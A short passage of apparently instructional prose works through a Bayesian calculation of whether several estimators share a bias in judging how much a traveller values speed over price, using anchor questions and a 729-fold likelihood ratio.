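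Five anchor questions could reveal a shared shift in the answers. The passenger's past bookings show how they trade speed against price, and the designer asks one of the companions about the same trade-offs. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of undervaluing speed if there is a shared shift, and a 10% chance if there are only slips. If four of the five answers undervalue speed, the odds of a shared shift rise by a factor of 9³ = 729. The probability that the true weight is 0.6 then rises from 3% to 95%, provided that people who underestimate how much the passenger values speed over price also underestimate how much the passenger values speed over room.
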